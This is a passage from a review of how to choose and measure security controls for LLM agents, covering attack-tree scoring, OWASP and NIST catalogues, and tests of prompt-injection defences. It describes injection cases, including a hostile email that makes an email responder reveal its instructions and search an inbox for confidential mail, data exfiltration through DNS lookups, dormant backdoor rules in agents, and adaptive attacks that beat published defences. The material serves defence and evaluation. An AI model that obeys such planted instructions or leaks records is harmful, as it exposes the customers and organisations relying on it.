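Nagaraja and Bahsi model each control as a change to one or more of the four ratings. Multi-factor authentication, for example, raises the privileges needed to impersonate a clinician from low to high. Each control also has a cost level from 1, for a small configuration change that users won't notice, to 4, for an organisation-wide programme with heavy running costs. The researchers then recalculate E for four sets of controls on two paths, prompt injection and orchestration errors (in which the attacker tampers with the orchestrator's tasks or data):

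| Steps hardened | Prompt injection: E and score | Cost levels | Orchestration errors: E and score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89, 7.5 | | 3.89, 7.5 | |
| Main preconditions only | 2.84, 6.5 | 3 | 2.84, 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 1.62, 5.3 | 2–3 | 1.62, 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Execution only | 2.22, 5.9 | 1–3 | 1.62, 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Both | 1.62, 5.3 | 2–4 | 1.62, 5.3 | 3–4 |

Scoring attack paths gives some useful results. Securing users' computers against hijacking has a limited effect on prompt injection, because attackers can steal a login instead. For orchestration errors, controls on execution, such as a list of permitted tasks, score as well as hardening every precondition, and some are cheaper. A design team that knew only the severity of each threat would have no reason to expect these results.

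The cost levels are harder to use. In the prompt injection path, hardening the main precondition costs "3" and hardening all of them costs "2–3", which looks no more expensive even though it includes the same control and five others. The numbers are the levels of the individual controls, and they can't be added up because the scale is ordinal. One of the study's questions was which controls reduce exploitability most per unit of cost, and that can't be answered with this scale. Unlike an estimate in dollars, the scale also doesn't show whether any of the controls is worth buying.

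The cost scale covers inconvenience to users but has no category for work that the system can no longer do. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured this loss for software that tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden transfers. The loss depended on how the agents were connected and which tools each one had. Designs that balance direct communication with isolation can reduce the loss, but design changes alone can recover only part of it. The same control could therefore block more work at one hospital than at another whose assistants are arranged differently.

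### Which controls earn credit

Any control that raises attack complexity from low to high cuts E by 43%, no matter how well it works. Nagaraja and Bahsi list several guardrails for prompt injection, including normalising unusual characters, marking off untrusted text, and filtering attempts to override instructions. Any one of them would lower the path's E from 3.89 to 2.22, and adding the others would not lower it further. Marking off untrusted text is the cheapest, at cost level 1, so a team that followed the scores would stop there. Natanzi and Tang warn that such markings don't create a hard boundary.

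Requiring a person to approve high-impact actions changes the rating for user interaction instead. On its own, this control would give an E of 2.84, so the formula ranks it below the text markings, and its cost level is four times as high. That ranking could be right if reviewers approve everything without reading it, but the method includes no evidence about either control.

Logs, alerts, audits and monitoring leave E unchanged by design. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that these controls limit the damage or shorten the attack but don't make it harder for an attack to succeed once, so they treat them as worthwhile additions outside the score. This keeps the meaning of E clear but leaves out a large part of a defender's options. In the support team's calculation, good logs were worth more than the mail filter.

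Controls that limit damage have the same problem, because the impact stays fixed at the goal. The ban on outside sending is the support team's best single control, but it would not lower the score if the scorer treated it as limiting damage, and would lower it only as much as a weak filter if the scorer treated it as making a step more complex.

The rules for combining steps can also leave a control's benefit out of the score. Hardening all preconditions includes two controls against stolen logins: multi-factor authentication (level 3) and session tokens that expire quickly (level 2). The tokens alone would reduce that step to 1.62. Since two other preconditions stay at 1.62, the path gets the same score with or without multi-factor authentication. Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as an advantage because it stops organisations from "double-paying" for controls. That would be true if every attacker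 could use every route equally well, but a criminal who is good at phishing may have no way to hijack a hospital computer, and blocking stolen logins would stop that criminal.

Human approval likewise doesn't lower the score in the last row of the prompt injection results, because the preconditions already limit the path's score to 1.62. But an attacker who has to get past two obstacles will usually succeed less often than one who faces only the harder of them. In the SaferAI models of AI-assisted attacks, which multiply the probabilities of the steps, both obstacles would lower the result.

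### An extra way in can lower the score

The majority rule for complexity can make a path look safer when the attacker gains an option. Suppose a path has one precondition and one execution step, both with low complexity and an E of 2.84, so the path's E is also 2.84. The attacker then finds a second way in, with high complexity and an E of 1.62. The easier way in is still there, so the attacker is no worse off. But the preconditions are now split evenly between low and high complexity, the tie makes the execution step "high", and the path's E falls to 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, although it lowers the estimated risk.

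The rule has the same effect on the prompt injection path. If the hospital added three obscure ways to hijack the assistant, all with high complexity, the preconditions would split four to four and the path's E would fall from 3.89 to 2.22, the same improvement as adding guardrails.

A simple fix is to score each way in separately, using its own complexity for the execution step, and keep the highest result. Adding another way in could then never lower the score. The fix also leaves all five prompt injection results in the table unchanged, so the majority rule wasn't needed to produce them.

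A more serious problem is that the tree omits a branch. All five of its preconditions for entry involve a user, a user's device or a user's session. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's companion study, however, the precondition for indirect injection is that the system reads outside sources without cleaning them. Someone who plants text in an outside medical database doesn't need a clinician's login. If the tree included this route, with the same ratings as the easiest existing one, hardening the five user-related preconditions would leave the path at 3.89 under the repaired rule. Guardrails on execution would still lower it to 2.22, and adding human approval as well would lower it to 1.62. The ranking of the options would reverse, and the control that earned no credit before would become the most valuable addition.

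### Attack graphs for other agents

Other researchers have mapped attacks on agents with graphs, which can represent steps that feed into several later ones. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) adapted MulVAL, an established program that works out attack routes through computer networks from a list of facts and rules. They applied it to a trip planner and an automatic email responder, and carried out attacks on both. In the attack on the responder, one hostile email got the system to reveal its instructions, and another then asked it to search the inbox for messages with subjects like "Confidential" and reply with the results.

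Gandhi and colleagues estimate an agent's risk by multiplying the number of its connections by the attack success rate (ASR) of its model. They score a path by multiplying the scores of its steps, then rank the paths by score. Unlike the CVSS method, this uses test results, but the ASRs come from three published papers and the researchers' own attacks, and rates from different tests are hard to compare. The multiplication can also count a step more than once. In the email responder, the data leak requires several steps that each depend on the first injection. Under the published rules, the injection enters the final score four times, so a 50% chance of injection would count as about 6%.

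*ATAG* treats a guardrail as either present or missing. The trip planner is open to injection only if its first agent lacks input cleaning, and every later step depends on that injection. Even poor input cleaning would therefore remove the whole path. Gandhi and colleagues leave the automatic choice of controls to future work.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, measured how attacks progress through an agent. They tested an Nvidia research assistant that searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, and refines the summary into a report. The researchers inserted hostile text into the user's request or directly into the search results, and scored from 0 to 1 how far the attack had succeeded at three points in the process. For text in the search results, the average score fell from 0.38 after the first summary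 to 0.17 in the final report, because later stages removed some of the attacker's content. For attacks in the user's request, it went from 0.42 to 0.44. The later stages therefore give some protection against hostile documents but none against a hostile user, so defenders have reason to check users' requests before they enter the process.

The researchers also tested a control. In a small set of scenarios, an instruction at the final stage not to include unrelated links or text cut the average score by about half, although at least one attack still succeeded fully in each scenario. None of the tree scores provides a measured effect like this at a known point in the system. The test doesn't show that the final stage is the best place for the instruction, because the researchers didn't try it elsewhere or check whether it made the reports less useful. The scores also assume that the assistant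 has already found the attacker's document, because the researchers put the hostile text straight into the search results. A defender would need to estimate separately how often the assistant would find such a document.

A graph of attack paths can help defenders choose controls without any scores. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers a hidden malicious rule that stays dormant in many agents until a later message triggers it. The rule could enter through tampered software before release, enter through an agent's memory afterwards, or spread from one agent to another. Matsuoka looks for cut sets, which are sets of controls that together break every route. Scanning the model before release isn't a cut set, because an attacker can plant the rule later. An outside check that must authorise each destructive action is a cut set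 by itself, because every route ends with the agent taking such an action.

Matsuoka avoids assuming that success rates from separate experiments carry over to a combined attack, but a cut set assumes that each control always works and that the graph has no missing routes. For the support assistant, a ban on outside email would be a cut set only if there were no other way out, but the SalesBleed attackers used DNS lookups. The scenario is also hypothetical, and Matsuoka found no public case of the complete attack up to early August 2026.

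Other recent studies also place controls on the links of a graph. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) looks for add-ons that are harmless alone but dangerous together, and suggests authorisation checks at the risky handoffs between them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, marks the links in its graph that a filter or validation step would block.

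### Choosing controls within a budget

Researchers in conventional cybersecurity have a formal method for this choice. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, describe a defender who picks a set of controls within a budget, after which the attacker takes the best remaining path. The defender tries to minimise

R = the highest value, over all paths, of p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the attacker's chance of completing one step with the chosen controls in place.

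In an invented example for the support assistant, hostile text reaches the model 60% of the time by email and 50% of the time through the contact form. The model then looks up another customer's record 80% of the time and sends it out 90% of the time, so the email route succeeds 43% of the time and the form route 36%. A mail filter that cuts the email figure from 60% to 10% would only push the attacker to the form, lowering R from 43% to 36%. A weaker control that halves the chance of the model sending the record would lower R to about 22%, because both routes need that step.

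According to Malacaria and Zhang, an existing solver typically finds the best set of controls for a graph with 20,000 nodes in under four minutes. The obstacle is that defenders don't know the effect of each control, which the two researchers say they can't observe and have to assume. Their scenarios are mostly conventional attacks such as ransomware, and the LLMs in their study choose the controls.

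Nagaraja and Bahsi also suggest that LLMs could draft attack-defence trees and propose controls for people to review. Malacaria and Zhang found that models often chose controls close to the calculated optimum when the graph was small and explicit, but became less reliable as graphs grew more complex. The models also rated a poor set of controls much higher when it was labelled "optimal", so Malacaria and Zhang recommend removing such labels before a model compares the options.

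## Do control catalogues and standards connect risks to controls?

Malacaria and Zhang's defender picks from a ready-made set of controls. Most companies get theirs from a published catalogue, which pairs each type of risk with countermeasures. The support team could use one to list defences within a day, without running any tests, but choosing between those defences is harder.

### What the main catalogues contain

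OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, the shortest of these catalogues, describes ten risks, each with attack scenarios and recommended mitigations. It covers models that work as one component of an application. OWASP covers agents that call tools and keep memories in a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The support assistant falls between these two categories, so the team would need both lists.

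OWASP also runs the AI Exchange, a longer reference work on AI threats and controls. The engineer Rob van der Veer founded it in 2022, and OWASP made it a flagship project in March 2025. Van der Veer also works on ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and on the European standards that support the EU's AI Act.

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, publishes ATLAS, a knowledge base that describes techniques attackers use against AI systems and links them to mitigations. A companion framework to ATLAS, *A Framework for Securing AI-Enabled Systems* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to select security controls that match the level of risk AI adds. This advice is sound, but an organisation can follow it only if it already knows the level of risk.

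The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is much larger, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The Alliance also publishes guidance for different roles, such as *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), which is for organisations that use AI services from others. A company that builds an assistant on another firm's model has to work out which objectives it must meet itself and which fall to the supplier.

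In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI, with separate overlays for AI assistants and agents. Each overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adds detail. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes, to AI. The draft labels outcomes as high, moderate or foundational priority. Unlike most catalogues, it gives an organisation an order to work in, although the order is the same for everyone who uses the profile.

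### One attack in three catalogues

The hostile email to the support assistant is an indirect prompt injection, and every catalogue has controls for it. The entry on prompt injection in OWASP's 2025 edition lists seven:

- limit the model's role in its standing instructions
- define what valid output looks like, and check it with ordinary code
- filter what goes into the model and what comes out
- give the system only the access it needs (least privilege)
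- require a person to approve high-risk actions
- separate and label content from outside
- attack the system regularly to test it.

The AI Exchange has a control specifically for indirect prompt injection, called input segregation, which marks off untrusted text so the model can tell it from instructions. Its general controls include human oversight and minimal privileges for the model. In 2025 the ATLAS entry on prompt injection linked to guardrails, guidelines in the model's instructions, safety training, and logging. MITRE has since added mitigations for agents, such as limits on their permissions and human approval of their actions.

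The catalogues agree on most of this, so the team can be fairly confident that it hasn't missed an obvious defence. But they don't give the size of any effect. In the team's own calculation, the mail filter did far worse than the ban on outside sending, while OWASP simply lists filtering and least privilege as two of seven items.

A control's position in a list doesn't settle how important it is. The Cloud Security Alliance's layered defence against prompt injection, described in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (Rempe, 2025), begins with hardened input handling. Dave Hayes, vice president of product at the software company FusionAuth, told the security firm ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. Both could be right if the list isn't ranked by importance, but a team that treated the first item as the top priority would, in Hayes's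 view, spend its money in the wrong place.

In its 2026 edition, OWASP considers it most effective to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This preference favours the ban on outside sending over the filter, as the calculation did. It also favours the limit on lookups, a narrower mail tool and human approval, but it doesn't rank these against one another. A limit on lookups might take an engineer two days, while human approval might need a new member of staff.

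Some entries have more structure. For example, OWASP arranges its mitigations for the disclosure of sensitive information in tiers that a team can adopt gradually, in order. The team still has to decide how many tiers to adopt.

No entry has a point at which the work is complete. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, also speaking to ReversingLabs, said of prompt injection that "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". The team could adopt all seven of OWASP's controls and still face some risk. To judge whether that risk was acceptable, it would need its own limit on losses. The seventh control, regular test attacks on the system, has no pass mark either.

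### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

The Top 10 ranks its risks, and the 2026 edition is the first to use incident data to do so. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that a practitioner vote counted for 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 incidents for 25%. OWASP's announcement confirms the use of incident data but doesn't give the split. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that the team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 1,075 (about 14%) had too little detail, leaving the 6,639.

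The project leaders gave the vote more weight than the incident data because they didn't want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgment. The data could still move an entry when the two sources disagreed widely. For example, misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software act on, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth place to seventh.

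Prompt injection, by contrast, would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. If OWASP had used a weighted average of ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which ranked similarly in the vote and the incident data, would have scored about 2 and taken first place instead. The published order must therefore depend on more detailed information than ranks, perhaps the size of each entry's lead in the vote. Readers who see only the ten positions can't tell whether first place was won narrowly or clearly.

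For a single company, the ranking summarizes other people's concerns and incidents. Neither the vote nor the incident count depends on what the company's system can reach, which controls it already has, or how much harm a failure would cause. Prompt injection tops the list for both the support assistant and a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, even though only the support assistant can send customer records to a stranger.

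Respan, which sells red-teaming software, suggests a useful exercise in its *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), in which a team names the feature that exposes its system to each of the ten categories. For the support assistant, the inbox opens it to prompt injection, the mail tool to excessive agency and the customer database to data disclosure. If the team can't name a feature for a category, either the category doesn't apply or the team has overlooked part of the system.

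In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, Eric (2026), a developer who writes on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, points to a diagram in the 2026 edition that may help more than the ranking. OWASP arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into the system on the outside, risks that turn a small failure into a large one (such as excessive agency) in the middle, and the final damage in the centre. Attacks move inwards, and defenders should work outwards from the damage they most need to prevent. Eric concludes that there is no standard entry to fix first, because the choice depends on which damage the system can least bear. The support team would start with "customer records leave the company" and reach the mail tool and the database before the inbox.

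Eric also read the mitigations for all ten risks and found that six of the risks call for much the same measures: least privilege, permission checks outside the model, and output checks at the point of use. This is a good reason not to address the risks one at a time in ranked order. A team that did so might buy an injection filter for the first risk before restricting the assistant's permissions, although the restriction would also help with the second, the third and several others. A control's value depends on all the risks it reduces, and a ranking of risks doesn't show that total.

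### How far to trust a crosswalk

Companies often have to satisfy several frameworks, so publishers provide crosswalks, tables that link the entries of one framework to those of another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. For example, a team that already follows an ISO standard can use the crosswalk to find which of that standard's controls address prompt injection and where the team has gaps.

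Each link is somebody's judgement. The Secure Controls Framework, a large general catalogue, shows this by giving each link a type and a strength. For example, it records that a NIST requirement to keep an inventory of AI systems "intersects with" its own control on asset inventories, with a strength of 5. The strength describes how far the two requirements overlap, but it could easily be misread as a measure of how well the control works.

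Links between risks and controls also go out of date. Only the first two of OWASP's ten entries kept their numbers in the 2026 edition. LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is now unbounded consumption, so a company that filed its limits on an agent's tools under LLM06 would appear to have a defence against runaway bills. OWASP has tried to prevent this. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new edition has a single appendix that maps its risks to nine frameworks and fixes the version of each. But Eric found that on 12 August, more than a week after the release, the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

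Many organisations now have a language model write the mappings because it takes minutes. Laura Voicu, a security data scientist, tested how well this works in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026). Voicu points out that such mappings have no official answer key and that simple accuracy can make a poor mapper look good. If 60% of the controls belong in one category, a program that always picks that category is right 60% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.

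Voicu had a model sort 20 controls from the AI Controls Matrix into the categories of FAIR-CAM, an extension of the FAIR method. FAIR-CAM separates controls that prevent, detect or respond to losses from those that find and correct weak controls and those that support decisions, such as policies. The classification matters when controls are included in a risk calculation, because a filter directly changes an attacker's chance of success and a policy about filters does not.

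The model agreed well with a human expert (kappa 0.847) and never invented a category. Voicu also reports a kappa of 0.924 across four raters, but three of the four were runs of the same model, so that figure partly measures the model's agreement with itself.

The model did worse on more demanding checks. For 11 of the controls, Voicu could derive a second answer from published crosswalks through the CIS Controls, a general security catalogue from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. The model matched that answer for only 7. Voicu attributes the four mismatches to different interpretations of the same control across crosswalks. If that is right, the published tables are partly responsible. When Voicu reworded controls without changing their meaning, the model kept its classification 79% of the time.

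The model did worst on pairs of descriptions that shared most of their words but differed in function, one about assessing a threat and the other about resisting it. It told 3 of the 8 pairs apart. With so small a sample, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but the mistake is serious. A support team that made it could record "review the assistant's exposure to hostile email" as a control that stops hostile email, and wrongly think it had a defence.

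The same caution applies to the crosswalk between AIVSS and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. OWASP released the crosswalk with version 0.8 of AIVSS to connect risk assessment with compliance work, and it also offers a two-way mapping between AIUC-1 and its list of agentic risks. With the crosswalk, a team that scores tool misuse as critical can look up the related requirements and ask a supplier for evidence of meeting them. This is clearly more useful than the score alone because it gives the team a next step. But the AIVSS formula still has three settings for mitigation, with no input for which requirements a system meets or how much each one helps.

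### When a baseline needs no measurement

It would be unfair to demand a measured effect for every control. In ordinary security, companies encrypt their connections, keep backups and remove the accounts of people who leave, and hardly any calculate the return first. The Center for Internet Security marks 56 of the 153 safeguards in its CIS Controls as a minimum for organisations of any size.

The support team's figures show why this is reasonable. Its expected loss with no new control was $86,700 a year, so a control that costs $500 a year pays for itself if it cuts that loss by 0.6%. If hostile campaigns were ten times rarer than the team assumed, a 6% cut would be enough. It doesn't take a careful experiment to believe that removing an unused tool or an old password from the assistant does at least that much, and running one would cost more than the control.

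Some controls also have a logical justification. If the database itself returns only the sender's record, the assistant can't pass on another customer's details, even if an email misleads it. Hayes argues more generally that nobody can guarantee what a model will do, but the rules on what its login can reach are fixed, and engineers can check them. He says that limiting a fooled agent to one record instead of the whole database turns a breach into a minor logged event.

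A shared baseline also helps organisations deal with each other. OWASP's documents have no legal force, but Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a minimum. A small company can ask its supplier about the ten risks even if it lacks the expertise to write such a list, and it learns something useful about the supplier if there is no answer on excessive agency.

### Where a baseline stops helping

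The argument weakens as controls get more expensive. The ban on outside sending costs the team $30,000 a year, so it must cut the expected loss by about 35% to pay for itself. If campaigns were ten times rarer, the expected loss would be $8,670, and the ban would cost more than it could save. A catalogue includes neither the expected loss nor how much a control would reduce it, and "least privilege" is good advice in both cases.

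Restrictions also make the system less useful. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that security staff will read OWASP's advice on containment as a reason to add another gate or approval step. He thinks that limiting an agent makes it less able to find and repair its own weaknesses, and would rather put effort into fast feedback when something goes wrong. He offers no evidence that agents repair themselves well enough to justify this approach, and feedback comes too late for a customer whose records have already left the company. His objection to gates is stronger. An approval step that delays every reply by a day makes the service worse for customers, but a team assessed with a checklist gets credit for the step regardless of the delay.

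Catalogues also lag behind new attacks, because they can only include what their contributors already know about. The 2026 Top 10 added programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output, which attackers can use to send data out. By then, EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that relied on specially built links, had been public for fourteen months. OWASP also put several new attacks into existing entries instead of creating new ones, which keeps the list short but can hide the change. For example, prompt injection now includes instructions concealed in images and audio. A company that ticked off "input filtering" in 2025 with a text-only filter would find the same control under the same heading in 2026, but its filter would miss an instruction inside a photograph of a damaged parcel. Limiting which records the assistant can look up would work just as well against the photograph as against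 the email.

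## How far can a measured control effect be trusted?

Catalogues rarely include measured effects, so a team usually has to run its own test or use someone else's. Suppose a test shows that the support team's mail filter cuts the success rate of hostile emails from 2% to 0.5%. That result applies to one set of attacks on one model with one set of tools. The filter may be much less effective in practice if attackers change their emails, the supplier changes the model or the company gives the assistant new powers.

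### Published defences against attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses a ready-made set of attacks, usually ones that other researchers have published. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. The original studies had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

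| Type of defence | Defences retested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95%, above 95%, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
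| A hidden check the attacker isn't meant to know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel did about as well as no defence |

Some of these defences had looked excellent against fixed attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Marking off untrusted text was also the cheapest guardrail in Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack trees, where it lowered a path's score as much as any other guardrail.

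The retest was deliberately harsh. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take. They also gave the attacker each filter's confidence score, whereas an attacker of the support assistant would see only its replies. However, attacks on MELON still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the defence worked, compared with 95% when the attacker did.

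The filter's real effect probably lies between the results of a fixed test and an adaptive one. In the support team's calculation, the filter saved about $47,000 a year and cost $10,000. Even if it did nothing against attackers who adapt, it would pay for itself as long as at least about a fifth of campaigns used familiar attacks. Nasr and colleagues also consider filters limited but useful, because they stop some unsophisticated attackers. The filter would be a poor choice as the customer database's only protection against a determined attacker.

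### New attacks on an unchanged system

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to indirect prompt injection. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of office tasks and measured them on another, so the higher rate did not come simply from tuning the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and workplace-chat settings. The model dates from 2024, so neither rate describes current models, but because only the attacks had changed, the comparison still shows how much the measured rate depended on them.

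CAISI also tried each of five attack goals 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The rise was much smaller than the formula for repeated attempts predicts, because some goals were much harder than others. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI found that data theft succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage than the harmless email. A control that stopped only the harmless email would lower the average success rate without preventing any harm.

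### One filter, two attackers

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes tests of one control against two attackers. The control is a set of "probes", which check what a tool returns for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against coding agents in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and then ran a stronger version on the same scenarios. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

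| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The probes cut the success rate by a similar percentage against the earlier and stronger attackers on two of the models. The cut was 85% with the earlier attacker and 80% with the stronger one on Opus 5, and 78% and 77% on Fable 5.1. But on Sonnet 5 it shrank from 70% to 19%. The 70% is uncertain because it is based on a drop from about 24 successes to about 7 in 8,000 attempts.

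The remaining risk changed much more. With the probes on, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.39% for the earlier attacker to 18.21% for the stronger one. The earlier attacker never succeeded in 29 of the 40 scenarios, while the stronger one succeeded at least once in all 40, with or without the probes. For an attacker who could make 200 attempts, the probes only delayed the first success. Opus 5 also did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but worse against the stronger one.

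Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive. Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. Attacks should therefore succeed less often in real use. A team that runs a coding agent could treat the two sets of results as low and high estimates and check whether it would choose the same control under both.

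The best results in the system card come from an easier kind of test. Anthropic tested browser agents with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each, compared with 29 successful attempts without the safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a similar result for Opus 5 in July, with no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. But the September testers of Fable 5.1 reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. The result shows that auto mode stops attacks not designed to beat it, and the original studies of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues examined had mostly shown the same about those defences.

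### When the model or the test changes

A company may not always be using the model it chose. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like misuse for hacking, Anthropic's classifier can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 56.87% is therefore a fair estimate for the product under those conditions but a poor measure of Fable 5.1's own resistance. Anthropic added the classifier to prevent misuse for hacking, but it made successful attacks on the product more likely.

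Default settings can also change without the testers noticing. Gray Swan found that some earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had used the models' extended reasoning because a default had changed. If a company measured its filter before such a change and never retested it, the result would be for a system it no longer runs.

A benchmark can also change between reports. Schneier reproduced Anthropic's July result for Opus 5, an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model on the same benchmark. The September report included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and its tests allowed requests to fall back to older models. A customer comparing the two figures might think that Opus 5 had become less safe, or that a newer model scoring 2% in September was no better than Opus 5 had been in July.

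New models can improve in one way and get worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test but refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison. Resistance to injection can also decline. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. A team that upgrades its model should repeat its tests even when the supplier describes the new version as safer.

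### When the tools change

A control's effect also depends on which tools the model uses. In the same system card, Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable through a graphical interface in one test and in coding in another. On Gray Swan's benchmark, built from attacks in public competitions, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when the model operated a graphical interface and in 0.3% when it wrote code. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts through the graphical interface, while its success rate in coding was at least 9%. The attackers and scenarios differed between the two tests, and the fallback to Opus 4.8 happened mostly in coding. So a company can't use a low rate in one setting to predict the rate in another.

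New permissions can increase the risk even if the filter works as well as before. Suppose a manager lets the support assistant search the whole customer database to spot duplicate accounts. The filter still lets through 0.5% of hostile emails, so a nightly test would show no change, but each successful attack can now expose every customer's data instead of a few customers' data.

### Controls that still work when the model is fooled

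Filters, warnings in the instructions and trained resistance are probabilistic controls. Each works some of the time, and a team can learn how often only by testing. Structural controls limit what can happen whatever the model does. For example, a team can remove the assistant's permission to send email. It can also separate untrusted text from tool use. The part of the system that reads an email then has no tools and can only fill in a form, and ordinary code acts on the form without seeing the email. Planted text could put a wrong value in the form, but it couldn't make the system do anything the form doesn't allow.

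Natanzi and Tang similarly separate deterministic controls from the robustness of the model. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists both conventional security measures for protecting agents, such as giving a system only the access it needs, and new ones, such as teaching a model which instructions take priority. The conventional measures are mostly structural, and the priority training is probabilistic.

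A system's design can be enough to predict the effect of a structural control. When Moulton and colleagues made personal records unreachable, all 50 requests for them failed, and a cleverly worded request would have failed too. But the prediction is reliable only if the description of the design is complete, and a route like the DNS lookups in the SalesBleed attack is easy to leave out.

Some controls look structural but depend partly on people. The ban on outside sending stops the assistant from leaking data by itself, but a planted instruction could still put another customer's details into a draft, and a busy employee might send it without noticing. The company therefore also relies on the employee's attention, which varies.

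### What a restriction costs, and how inaction can pass a test

Restrictions reduce the useful work a system can do. The ban on outside sending, for example, leaves staff to send every reply. An assistant that works through a fixed form can't handle a request the form doesn't cover, such as sending a copy of an invoice to the customer's accountant.

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, measured the effect of a fixed rule that limits when a model may act. The model sorts intrusion-detection alerts by type of attack. The rule accepts the model's answer only if exactly one type passes a confidence threshold, and otherwise sends the alert to a human analyst. Li aimed to keep wrong automatic labels to at most 5% of all alerts, and tested six open models on three datasets. On average, the system labelled 83.4% of alerts correctly without help and left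 nearly all the rest to people.

The average includes some very poor results. With one model on one dataset, the system labelled 6.3% of alerts correctly and 3.6% wrongly, and passed the other 90% to people. It stayed under the 5% limit, although more than a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. A different threshold would hardly have helped, because none that met the limit would have let the system label more than about 12% of alerts.

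Li explains the problem with a simple formula:

R = A × Q

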